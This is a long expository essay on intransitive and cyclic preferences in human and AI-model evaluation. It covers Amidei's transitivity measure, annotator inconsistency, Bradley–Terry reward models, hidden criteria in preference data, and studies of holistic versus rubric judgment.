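The steady decline rules out the possibility that the student picked prize or chance at random for each pair, because the distance between the gambles would then have made no difference. The decline fits weighing best, although a threshold that varied from one choice to the next could also produce a gradual decline.

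A mixture of more than these two orderings can come closer, which is why the triangle inequality test didn't reject it. But it needs strange orderings. At the limit of the inequality, where the probabilities are 0.65, 0.55 and 0.20, the student must rank e first, a second and c last 45% of the time. Gamble c lies between the other two in both prize and chance of winning, so it's hard to think of a criterion that would put it last.

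Ranyard and colleagues found that this student's choices were more than 10,000 times as probable under the weighing model as under the mixture model. This is compatible with the mixture model's p-value of .34, because the significance test only tests whether the best-fitting mixture could have produced the choices, while the Bayesian comparison averages over all the mixtures the model allows, most of which fit this student badly.

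Models with cyclic majority preferences were best supported for six of Tversky's eight students, with the weighing model best for five and the threshold rule for one. Across all five experiments, such models did best for 41 of the 90 people whose data were available. Some of these people had qualified through a pretest, but in the three experiments without one, such models still did best for 31 of 77. Most were again closer to weighing than to a threshold. Tversky's gambles may therefore be better evidence of stable cyclic preferences than of people switching between criteria.

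Birnbaum had criticised an earlier version of this analysis. Because it uses only the overall share of choices for each pair, it can't show that anyone held a cyclic preference at a particular moment. Both models imply that a feature on which two gambles are equal has no effect on the choice. Birnbaum and colleagues tested this on more than 1,500 people and found strong violations of this prediction, even among the few who were systematically intransitive. The weighing model may describe choices among Tversky's gambles well even if people don't actually decide that way.

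Some people seem to have stable cyclic preferences, but most don't, even when the items are designed to produce them. A test that uses only the share of choices for each pair can count a judge's slips as a cyclic preference, or miss a cycle that the judge held for only part of the session.

### Consistent judges with the wrong criterion

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and trust a judge because the answers contain no cycles. A judge who consistently uses the wrong criterion passes both the tests for cycles and a retest. If the task is to compare the three train sentences for fluency but the judge counts grammatical errors, K is 1 and every triangle inequality holds, even though the judge ranks the least fluent sentence first.

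Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may read "helpful" as "informative", another as "emotionally supportive" and a third as "actionable". Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. When these annotators disagree, developers may conclude that they have different values and build a model that caters to each of them. If the annotators instead interpreted the question differently, the remedy is to improve the question.

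The paper sorts annotators' responses into genuine preferences and three other types. A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no preference but has to answer. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artefact comes from a failure of the task, such as a misread instruction. To tell the types apart, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether people give the same answer at different times, with different wordings and in different orders, and whether they take the same position on related items.

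Detecting non-invariance requires other methods, such as interviewing annotators about what they took the question to mean, or testing whether people from different groups who otherwise answer alike respond differently to a particular item.

The paper applies some of its checks to two existing datasets. Both contain scores out of 100 for single items, so there are no pairs or cycles. In PRISM, a collection of rated conversations with chatbots, the same person's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). The paper also reports that the median annotator was inconsistent 56% of the time. The gap suggests that many annotators contributed only a few cases each, so the 20% figure is probably more reliable.

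The researchers then looked at 44 of these cases in which the exchange was identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second, which would be a change of criterion on a single item. But they inferred this from the content and the scores, without asking the annotator.

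PluriHarms asked 100 people to rate how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The requests included three pairs that meant the same thing in different words. The same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 cases (17%). One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

The more consistent half of the annotators also rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Some of this association may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The result also doesn't show that the consistent annotators were right. They may have been applying a broader idea of harm, in which case removing the others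 would favour their interpretation of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve models trained on the data.

### Data that separate the explanations

Repeating pairs is a good start because it separates unstable answers from stable ones. If a judge gives the same three answers every time, slips and random switching are unlikely to explain the cycle. But repetition can't distinguish a threshold rule from a stable cyclic preference, and it can't always distinguish slips from switching. When grammar and fluency rank three sentences in opposite orders, a judge who goes by fluency and slips 10% of the time gives the same pattern of answers as one who switches to grammar 10% of the time.

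A fixed rule always produces the same cycle from the same three items, so cycles in both directions count against it. But cycles in only one direction don't prove that there is a rule. Birnbaum shows that if 100 people share the same transitive ordering and err 20% of the time on every pair, about 13 will produce the cycle that needs one error and only about three will produce the opposite cycle, which needs two. Random switching can also favour one direction, as in the calculation for May's marriage partners.

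Separate judgments on each criterion are more informative. If the evaluator also asks which sentence in each pair is more grammatical and which is more fluent, they can compare the overall answers with the answers on each criterion.

| Explanation | The same pair shown again soon | Overall answers compared with separate judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The answer sometimes changes, even when the criteria agree | Nearly all match one criterion |
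| Random switching | The answer changes only when the criteria disagree | Some match each criterion, whatever the size of the differences |
| Threshold rule | The answer stays the same | The criterion that matches depends on the difference in grammar |
| Stable cyclic preference | The answer stays the same | Differences on both criteria affect the answer |

To tell the last two apart, the evaluator can edit a sentence slightly, for example by raising B's fluency from 4 to 5 and leaving its grammar at 3. A judge who follows the threshold rule will still prefer A, because the two are close in grammar and A is more fluent. A judge who squares differences in grammar and multiplies differences in fluency by 0.75 will now prefer B, by 1 to 0.75.

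Separate judgments of each criterion can also expose a judge who consistently uses the wrong one. If the task is to judge fluency, but someone's answers match their own judgments of grammar wherever fluency and grammar conflict, they have probably misunderstood the task. The evaluator needs enough pairs on which the criteria conflict, because a judge who uses the wrong criterion still gives the right answer on the others. Collecting the separate judgments after the overall ones is safer, since asking about grammar may make the judge pay more attention to it.

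Asking judges for their reasons takes less work, but choice blindness makes explanations given afterwards unreliable. Having people think aloud while they choose avoids part of that problem. Montgomery used this method with Tversky's gambles in a 1977 experiment. According to Ranyard and colleagues, participants did compare the gambles one feature at a time, but only one participant's comments showed clearly whether that participant was weighing the differences or applying a threshold.

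## Why evaluation needs one fixed criterion

An evaluator who wants to know which of two systems writes more grammatical text needs judges to compare the texts on grammar. A judge who decides some pairs by fluency instead "compromises the object of the specific evaluation", as Amidei puts it. The argument for this has three premises, and people who disagree with the conclusion reject different ones.

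| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| The evaluation asks which system is better in one stated respect. | The aim is to learn what people prefer, and their preferences may really be cyclic. |
| A comparison is evidence about that respect only if the judge decided it in that respect. | Answers about other respects cancel out over many judgments. |
| Judges decided some of the comparisons in another respect. | Judges rarely switch. |

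If all three premises are true, the evaluator can't answer their question from the total number of wins alone. The right system may still have the most wins, but the evaluator can't tell that from the total.

The six search assessors whose answers were 99% transitive give some support to the objection that judges rarely switch criteria. But the objection fails whenever a task forces a choice between two texts that are equal on the criterion, because the judge then has to guess or use something else. People who defend holistic judgments such as "overall quality" also reject the first premise, but they can do so without believing in cyclic preferences.

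### A wrong result without a cycle

Suppose judges see 100 pairs of sentences, one from system A and one from system B in each pair, and must say which is more grammatical. In 50 pairs, one sentence is more grammatical than the other. In the other 50, both are equally grammatical, so the judges choose by fluency instead, and B is much more fluent.

| Pairs | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50 that differ in grammar | 35 | 15 |
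| 50 that are equally grammatical | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 40 | 60 |

A was more grammatical in 35 pairs, B was more grammatical in 15, and neither was more grammatical in the other 50. Yet the evaluator reports that B is more grammatical, by 60 to 40. If the judges had tossed a coin for the 50 tied pairs, A would have won by about 60 to 40, so using fluency to decide them reversed the result.

Consistency checks wouldn't detect this. The pairs share no sentences, so there are no triples to check. Even if the judges compared every sentence with every other, their answers would contain no cycles, because using fluency only to break exact ties in grammar produces a transitive order. Amidei's K would be 1, and the judges would give the same answers in a retest. They would also agree with one another if they had similar ideas of fluency.

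Collecting more data would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. If the systems were equally likely to win each pair, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur in about 6% of samples of 100 pairs. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, B would win by 600 to 400, and a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a billion samples.

The winner also depends on how many pairs tie on grammar. If A wins 70% of the pairs that differ in grammar and 10% of the rest, A leads overall only if fewer than a third of the pairs tie on grammar. As both systems make fewer grammatical errors, more pairs tie, and the evaluation could switch from favouring A to favouring B, even though A still wins 70% of the pairs that differ in grammar.

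### What the counting score measures

Amidei's method of turning preferences into scores rests on a precise theorem. For a finite set of items, it is possible to give each item a number *f* so that

a ⪰ b exactly when *f*(a) ≥ *f*(b)

if and only if the preferences are transitive and cover every pair.

One suitable *f*(x) is the number of items that x is at least as good as, including x itself. If a ⪰ b, then by transitivity a is at least as good as every item that b is at least as good as, so *f*(a) ≥ *f*(b). If b is strictly better than a, then b's count includes every item in a's count plus b itself, so *f*(b) > *f*(a).

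The theorem doesn't require ⪰ to mean the same thing for every pair. The judges in the example with 100 pairs would produce perfectly good scores if they compared every sentence with every other. But the scores would represent "more grammatical, or equally grammatical and more fluent", and an evaluator who didn't know that the judges had also used fluency would mistake them for grammar scores.

Even with a fixed criterion, these counts of wins show only the order of the texts. Three texts with 0, 1 and 2 errors win 2, 1 and 0 comparisons against each other, and so do three texts with 0, 1 and 20 errors. If ten texts with five errors each are added to the second set, the original three win 12, 11 and 0 comparisons, although they haven't changed. Any other numbers in the same order would represent the judge's answers equally well.

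Evaluators therefore shouldn't average these scores as if they were measurements. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that the theorem economists use to justify averaging utilities has no counterpart for rankings. They also note that a system can win more than half of its comparisons and still be the worse choice if it sometimes fails catastrophically. A meaningful result requires a fixed criterion, but even then counting wins isn't enough. Amidei leaves weighting preferences by strength to future work.

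### Bradley–Terry scores under a cycle

Many reward models, the models that learn to predict people's choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback, use a formula in which the size of a difference does matter. In the Bradley–Terry model, each text has a score *u*, and the probability that a judge prefers a to b is

P(a ≻ b) = e^*u*(a) / (e^*u*(a) + e^*u*(b))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers look for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable.

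If every pair appears equally often, the best scores satisfy a simple condition, which follows from a derivation by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. For each text, add up its predicted chances of winning against each of the other texts. The sum must equal the sum of the shares of comparisons it actually won. (If one text always wins, its best score is infinite, so developers may add a small penalty for large scores.)

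Suppose judges always prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each text always beats one opponent and always loses to the other, so its observed win rates add up to 1. Equal scores predict a win rate of one half against each opponent, which also adds up to 1. No unequal scores fit as well. For example, scores of 1, 0 and −1 would give the three answers probabilities of 73%, 73% and 12%, so the chance of getting all three would be about 6%, compared with 12.5% for equal scores.

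The model therefore predicts a 50% chance of either text winning in every pair, although the judges always make the same choice for a given pair. It would give the same scores if the judges couldn't tell the three texts apart. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent people's preferences only if those preferences contain no cycles, and that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

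### When nobody records the criterion

The criterion behind an answer and the annotator's identity are both examples of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks texts by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average share of the vote against the others. This follows from the condition on sums, because a text with a higher observed sum needs a higher score to match it.

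A judge who switches criteria can rank the three train sentences in different orders. The order is s1 ≻ s2 ≻ s3 by grammaticality and s2 ≻ s3 ≻ s1 by fluency. Suppose judges choose the criterion at random and use grammaticality 60% of the time.

| Sentence | Share won against s1 | Against s2 | Against s3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| s2 | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| s3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

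The reward model ranks s2 first, even though s1 is the most grammatical sentence, most answers are about grammar, and s1 beats each of the other sentences 60% of the time. This happens because s2 beats s3 on both criteria. Judges would have to use grammaticality more than two thirds of the time for s1 to rank first.

The result also depends on which sentences the judges compare. With only s1 and s2, s1 would win by 60 to 40, so the comparisons with s3 put s2 ahead. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about reward models in general: an answer's score reflects how it compares with the other answers in the training data.

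Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of an unrecorded criterion on a well-known set of chatbot comparisons. People had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves, with no label showing which criterion applied to each comparison. They then gave the models pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful information.

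| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Matched people's choices of the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A model trained on judgments made under two criteria is a compromise between them, which may be better for a chatbot than either extreme. But no one chose how much weight each criterion got. That depended on which answers people happened to compare and how often each criterion applied.

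Mixed criteria can sometimes be detected from the data. The researchers also trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer, and measured how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explained. In one version, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the combined data. In another version, ranking answers by the low end of their range reduced the share of harmful answers that scored higher, from 32.1% to 13.4%, without affecting accuracy on helpfulness. The method works without information about which criterion applied, but it wouldn't detect the problem in the example with 100 pairs, because a single score for each sentence would fit those judges' answers perfectly.

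### Whether switching averages out

When judges sometimes switch criteria, the effect can disappear over thousands of answers. If the 50 equally grammatical pairs had split 25 to 25, A would have won by 60 to 40 overall. If they had split 30 to 20 in favour of B, A, the right system, would still have won by 55 to 45. The result is correct as long as B's lead on the switched pairs is smaller than A's lead of 20 on the others, but an evaluator who has only the total can't check this.

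Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds a random amount to the value of each text, independently and with the same distribution for every text, the reward model will normally rank texts by their average value. Lapses of attention might behave like this, but switching between grammar and fluency doesn't. When a judge switches to fluency, all texts that are more fluent than grammatical gain value together, and those that are more grammatical than fluent lose it. If one system tends to write fluent text and the other grammatical text, these switches consistently favour one of them.

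If an evaluator asks about grammar but judges sometimes use fluency instead, even a correct ranking by average value would rank the texts on a mix of the two, weighted by how often judges used each. That ranking might be useful, but it would not necessarily show which text has better grammar.

Answers about fluency are indirect evidence about grammar, since fluent texts are usually more grammatical. This weakens the premise that only answers about grammar count. But the relationship may not hold for the two systems being compared. In the example, B is more fluent but less grammatical than A. To check whether fluency predicts grammar for A and B, the evaluator would need separate judgments of grammar, which would already answer the original question.

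Collecting more answers of the same kind can't solve this. B would also win by 60 to 40 if every judge judged only grammar and B were more grammatical in 60 of the 100 pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related general result: if the context remains hidden, no method can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited comparisons.

### Treating cycles as information

Other researchers object to requiring a single ranking. If people really have cyclic preferences, a model that ranks all the options in one order loses information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the assumption of transitivity a "decisive disadvantage" of models such as Bradley–Terry.

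*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single score with several coordinates. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle and beats any answer less than half a turn ahead of it. Three evenly spaced answers therefore form a cycle, because each beats the one a third of a turn ahead. The strength of the preference for answer i over answer j is proportional to sin(θⱼ − θᵢ), where θ is an answer's angle.

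This version cannot represent an answer that beats all three members of a cycle, because those three can't all be within the same half-turn. More coordinates help only in some cases. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem by adding an ordinary score to the cyclic part, so that an answer with a high enough score can beat every member of a cycle.

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on four sets of cyclic preferences. It predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley–Terry models were right 50% to 63% of the time. No single ranking can match more than two of the three preferences in a cycle. But the researchers had made the cycles by switching criteria. They took ratings of chatbot answers for honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness and instruction following, then looked for sets of answers that would form a cycle if, say, honesty decided one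 pair and helpfulness the next. Huang and colleagues built their cyclic test data in the same way. Recording the criterion used for each pair would remove these cycles, because the ratings on each criterion are transitive.

Zhang and colleagues argue that preference cycles can occur "even without changing the criteria", using three answers to a question about the Mississippi Arts Center as an example. They suggest that people might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B describes the right institution, and C to A because C is thorough. They attribute the last two preferences to different evaluators. Because both the reason and the evaluator change, the example doesn't show that anyone would have cyclic preferences under a fixed criterion. The paper's ratings don't support the cycle either, since C scores higher than B on three of the four criteria.

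The benefits vary on ordinary preference data. On a benchmark for reward models, Zhang and colleagues' approach raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. On a newer benchmark, Huang and colleagues found that it had no advantage over Bradley–Terry with the larger model, while their combined model raised the score from 70.1% to 71.0%. These benchmarks test whether a model picks the better answer, so a higher score doesn't show that people's preferences were cyclic.

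Munos and colleagues go further and change the goal of training. Their preference model takes two answers and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. They then train a chatbot towards a Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no alternative beats more than half the time. If three answers form a perfect cycle, the equilibrium is to give each a third of the time. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to models that generate images.

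An example with three types of people choosing among three answers illustrates the advantage. Each type has one strong preference and is otherwise indifferent. If the types are equally common, each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and loses two thirds of its comparisons with the other. If the first type is slightly less common, training on a reward model produces a chatbot that always gives the first answer, and if it is slightly more common, the chatbot always gives the second. The equilibrium changes only gradually and keeps all three answers in use.

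The objection is a good one when developers want to know what people would choose. Groups can have cyclic preferences, and Birnbaum's experiments suggest that some individuals do too. But a more flexible model doesn't help if the judges answered the wrong question. A preference model trained on the 100 pairs of sentences would predict that people choose B about 60% of the time. That prediction would be accurate about the judges' choices, but it would still be wrong to conclude that B is more grammatical.

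Developers can keep criteria separate and still allow for cycles. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare chatbot answers using a checklist for each prompt. Cycles were less common when the model judged one item at a time than when it gave a single verdict on the whole list, but they still occurred. The researchers therefore developed a training method that allows for cycles on each item and concentrates on the item where the chatbot is doing worst. On one chatbot test, this method scored 49.2, compared with 44.2 for a version that used the single verdict. On another, the scores were almost the same (55.4 and 55.3), and the single-verdict version did slightly better after correcting for answer length.

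## Vague criteria such as overall quality

Many evaluations have no fixed criterion because they ask only which text is better overall. Amidei claims that the transitivity measure is "less appropriate" when a criterion is very general and "prone to unstable interpretation". Amidei also claims that intransitivity under such a criterion isn't strictly a failure of the judge's consistency "as stability". Stability is Krippendorff's term for whether a judge gives the same answers at a later time.

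The second claim supports the first. Amidei offers K as a measure of stability, so if a general criterion can lower K while the judge remains stable, K no longer measures what it should. But "less appropriate" doesn't mean that K is useless for overall quality, and Amidei doesn't say how general a criterion has to be before the problem becomes serious.

Whether the judge is stable depends on why they change aspect. A judge who follows a threshold rule gives the same cyclic answers every time, so Amidei is right about that judge. But a judge who picks one of two unrelated aspects at random for each pair is unstable in the ordinary sense, even if they never misjudge either aspect. They would change about a quarter of their answers in a retest, because the two aspects disagree on half the pairs and the judge uses a different aspect the second time in half of those.

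### The sorites paradox

Amidei compares the problem to the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand still leaves a heap. But if that is true every time, you can keep removing grains until a single grain counts as a heap. The paradox arises because "heap" has no sharp boundary.

Similarly, if someone makes a fluent paragraph worse in a hundred steps, each too small to notice, a judge who may declare ties will tie every version with the next one but prefer the first to the last. This is the same failure as in the chains of ties described earlier, and the judgments don't form a cycle.

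A vague word doesn't always cause trouble in comparisons. For example, "taller than" is transitive even though "tall" has no sharp boundary. A judge who compares two texts only has to know which one is better, not where good quality begins. The sorites paradox affects relative judgments only when the differences are too small for the judge to see.

Amidei's explanation is instead that judges use different aspects to assess different items, whereas removing sand from a heap changes only the number of grains. People call a criterion vague for at least three reasons, and each affects judges' answers differently.

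| Why the criterion is vague | Example | Effect on one judge's answers |
|---|---|---|
| It has borderline cases | Two versions of a paragraph differ by one comma | Chains of ties fail |
| It covers several aspects without fixed weights | "Quality" includes accuracy, style and detail | Strict cycles can occur, even if every difference is obvious |
| People read the word differently | One judge takes "quality" to mean accuracy, another takes it to mean style | None, but the judges disagree with each other |

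The sorites comparison fits borderline cases. They can also produce cycles if the task forces a choice, because the judge then has to guess. Suppose a judge can't tell A from B or B from C, but can see that A is better than C. The two guesses complete a cycle a quarter of the time, as often as if the judge had guessed on all three pairs.

The comparison doesn't fit words that people interpret differently, as annotators may with "helpful". These differences affect K only if an individual annotator's interpretation changes during the task, which amounts to switching criteria.

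The sorites paradox only partly explains how judgments on a criterion with several aspects can form a cycle. Suppose an editor writes eleven drafts of a report, each of which leaves out one more fact than the draft before but reads noticeably better. A judge who thinks that one missing fact doesn't matter, but that two do, prefers every draft to the one before it and also prefers the first draft to the last. As in the sorites paradox, the judge assumes that one more missing fact makes no difference. But this leads to a strict cycle only because readability decides between neighboring drafts. If all the drafts were equally readable, the judge would call each neighboring pair a tie.

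The rule is Tversky's lexicographic semiorder, and the drafts are like the car buyer's optional extras. The number of cycles depends on the threshold. If the judge ignores one missing fact, only 9 of the 165 triples are cycles, and K is 0.78. If the judge ignores up to five, 55 triples are cycles, the most possible with eleven items, and K is −0.33. Every draft then wins five comparisons, so counting wins produces an eleven-way tie.

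### How K falls as the number of aspects grows

Amidei doesn't calculate how much a general criterion should lower K, but the calculation is simple for a judge who switches at random. Suppose that "overall quality" covers *m* unrelated aspects. The judge has a transitive order on each aspect, but picks one of them at random for every pair and may not declare ties. There are three possibilities for a triple:

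- If the judge uses the same aspect for all three pairs, there can't be a cycle.
- If the judge uses one aspect for two pairs and another for the third, the chance of a cycle is 1/6.
- If the judge uses three different aspects, the answers have nothing to do with each other, and the chance of a cycle is 1/4, as with guessing.

Weighting these chances by how often each case occurs gives an overall chance of (*m* − 1)/(4*m*). For strict preferences, K is 1 minus four times the share of cycles, so here it equals 1/*m*.

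| Number of aspects | Share of triples that are cycles | K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16.7% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 20.8% | 0.17 |

If the judge uses some aspects more often than others, K is the sum of the squares of the aspects' shares, *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₘ². This is the chance that the judge uses the same aspect for two given pairs. A judge who uses one aspect 80% of the time and four others 5% of the time each has a K of 0.65.

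A judge who switches between six aspects therefore looks almost like someone guessing, despite assessing every aspect perfectly. This is a good reason to accept Amidei's first claim. But the formula assumes that the aspects are unrelated, and in real texts they usually aren't. If all six aspects ranked the texts in the same order, K would be 1 no matter how often the judge switched between them.

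### Narrower names

Asking about fluency instead of overall quality helps only if "fluency" refers to one thing, and in published evaluations it often hasn't. In *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020) compared three evaluations of "fluency" from that year. One asked about fluency without explaining it, one asked whether a poem was grammatical and well formed, and one asked whether a question "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic".

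Even specialists disagree on how many criteria the last of these definitions contains. The 2020 paper counted three, because it divided logic into whether the question makes sense in itself and whether it fits facts outside the text. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) counted two, grammaticality and coherence.

"Coherence" isn't much clearer than "overall quality". Different evaluations have used it to describe a poem with a thematic structure, a question that fits the questions before it, and a sentence that has any meaning. One defined it as grammaticality and fluency.

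In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) studied 165 papers on text generation, which contained 478 evaluations and used 204 different names for criteria. They tried to work out what each evaluation had actually measured and ended up with 71 distinct criteria.

| Name in the papers | Different criteria, or combinations of criteria, behind it |
|---|---|
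| Fluency | 15 |
| Readability | 10 |
| Coherence | 8 |
| Quality | 5 |
| Clarity | 4 |

Surprisingly, "quality" had fewer meanings than "fluency", but that doesn't make it more precise. Some of its five meanings were very broad, such as "quality of outputs", so judges could interpret the same one in many different ways. A name that more papers use also has more chances to acquire new meanings.

The counts are rough because most of the papers left out the information needed to identify the criterion. Of the 478 evaluations, 279 had no definition of the criterion and 311 had no record of the question. When nine of the researchers independently classified the same ten papers, their agreement on the criterion was only 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Working in pairs raised it to 0.19. The researchers then revised their guidelines before classifying all 165 papers. If experts who have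 the whole paper find it this hard to tell what an evaluation measured, annotators who see only a short question may well struggle too.

Howcroft and colleagues found 50 questions that mentioned more than one criterion, most often two. They point to evidence that such questions get more varied answers because people weigh the criteria differently, a problem that "overall quality" has on a larger scale.

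The question that judges see matters more than the criterion's name in the paper. The 2025 taxonomy gives the example of an evaluation of "naturalness" that asked judges, "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" An utterance that a native speaker could easily produce may still be unnatural in context, such as a question about whether your bank account is overdrawn in the middle of cooking instructions.

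Better definitions also have limits. The taxonomy defines a more fluent system as one that produces more fluent output, because words like "grammatical" or "readable" would bring in other criteria. This keeps the criteria separate in the definitions but leaves judges to decide what makes a text fluent. "Quality of outputs" is at the top of the taxonomy, above all 111 specific criteria, so a question about overall quality could in principle be about any of them. Belz, Mille and colleagues (2024) found that researchers were still using widely different names and definitions despite the warnings in 2020.

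### Models that confused criteria

Language models used as judges have also had trouble distinguishing criteria. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, a smaller model trained for evaluation. Newer models have since surpassed all three. The researchers damaged good texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular aspect of quality, and measured how far the models' scores fell. The table shows some of the drops for GPT-3.5, in points.

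| Damage | Grammaticality | Fluency | Informativeness | Absence of contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 3.27 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.52 | 3.68 |
| A deleted sentence | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

A wrong fact lowered the score for grammaticality by 2.78 points, although a false sentence can be perfectly grammatical. Deleting a sentence, however, hardly affected the score for informativeness. GPT-4 was better at detecting damage relevant to the criterion being scored, but worse at ignoring other damage.

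Longer definitions changed the models' scores very little, and telling the models to use only the given criterion helped slightly and unreliably. When the researchers gave no criterion, the models still gave lower scores for bad grammar and contradictions. The models seem to have applied a default standard of quality whatever the criterion was called.

People did better. With detailed definitions, the 40 annotators judged which aspects the damage affected as the researchers expected in 94.4% of cases. But they also overlooked repetition when they judged fluency, although the definition mentioned it.

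The models scored texts one at a time, so the experiment can't show how many cycles they would have produced. But a judge that applies the same default standard whatever the criterion is called could have a high K for every criterion.

### Evidence that holistic choices are more consistent

If a vague question encourages people to switch between aspects, people who think about each item as a whole should be less consistent than people who analyse it. Research on consumers has found the opposite. Son (2005), in *Holistic versus Analytical Processing in Preference Transitivity*, reports four experiments in which people chose between pairs of products. They made more transitive choices in these conditions:

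- They thought of three people who would like each product, instead of three of its features.
- They considered why they would buy each product, instead of how they would use it.
- They chose products for the distant future, instead of the near future.
- They had just done an unrelated task that encouraged them to look at the whole picture, instead of the details.

Son concludes that holistic thinking makes preferences more transitive. Lee, Amir and Ariely (2009), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, found something similar in five experiments on product choice, where people who relied more on their emotional reactions chose more consistently. Choices were also more consistent for products that provoked a stronger emotional response.

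These results fit Tversky's suggestion that people are more likely to be transitive when they form an overall view of each item.

Son's result is strong evidence against the idea that vague questions always make judges inconsistent. It is weaker evidence against Amidei's claims, because the experiments varied how people thought about a general question, not how general the question was. None of the four comparisons was between choosing the better product overall and choosing, say, the more durable one. Someone who thinks about three features of a product is also not using one fixed criterion, because they have no rule for combining the features, and switching is most likely when there is no such rule.

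People can also judge a product consistently but base their judgment on the wrong thing, such as the packaging. This may be fine for a shopper, who can want whatever they like, but not for an evaluator who needs to know which product works better.

### Lawyers and legal work

Another argument for holistic judgment, besides consistency, is that experts may recognise good work without being able to list everything that makes it good, so a list of criteria can leave out what matters most. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting a summary of a credit agreement or preparing questions for a client. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended quality levels: excellent, good and intermediate.

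The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience and alternated between two methods. For one task, a lawyer scored an answer at each level with a rubric, a checklist that legal experts had written for that task. For the next task, the lawyer compared the three answers two at a time and chose the better one in each of the three pairs.

| Measure | Holistic comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
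| Share of individual comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Comparison won clearly on all three measures. The difference between the rank correlation of 0.908 and the 66.9% comes from pooling. The correlation uses the combined judgments of about 17 lawyers per task, so it can be high even if each lawyer is right only two times out of three. The 66.9% is a better guide to how well one lawyer could recover the order.

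Lawyers could not declare ties in the comparisons and had to choose "even if it feels like a coin toss", so some answers may have been guesses or depended on minor details. Rubric scores could tie, and Yang and colleagues counted a tie as half right.

Answers from different quality levels tied on individual rubric items in about three-quarters of cases. Excellent answers got more points than intermediate ones 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. The rubrics therefore barely distinguished the answers, and a rubric focused on how the answers differed might have worked better. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items did concern qualities that the researchers had varied, but most of those items were about completeness.

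The experiment also changed both the type of judgment and the use of criteria at once. Lawyers made either relative judgments without a list of criteria or absolute judgments with one. None compared two answers on a single named criterion, such as precision. The results are good evidence for holistic comparison over these particular rubrics, but they can't show whether it is better than comparison by a fixed criterion.

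### How much length explains

In 99.3% of the original pairs, the answer with the higher intended quality was also the longer one. To test the effect of length, the researchers had a model rewrite the worse answer in some pairs to make it longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the lawyers then repeated 300 of their earlier comparisons with the new versions. The excellent answer's win rate in these comparisons fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

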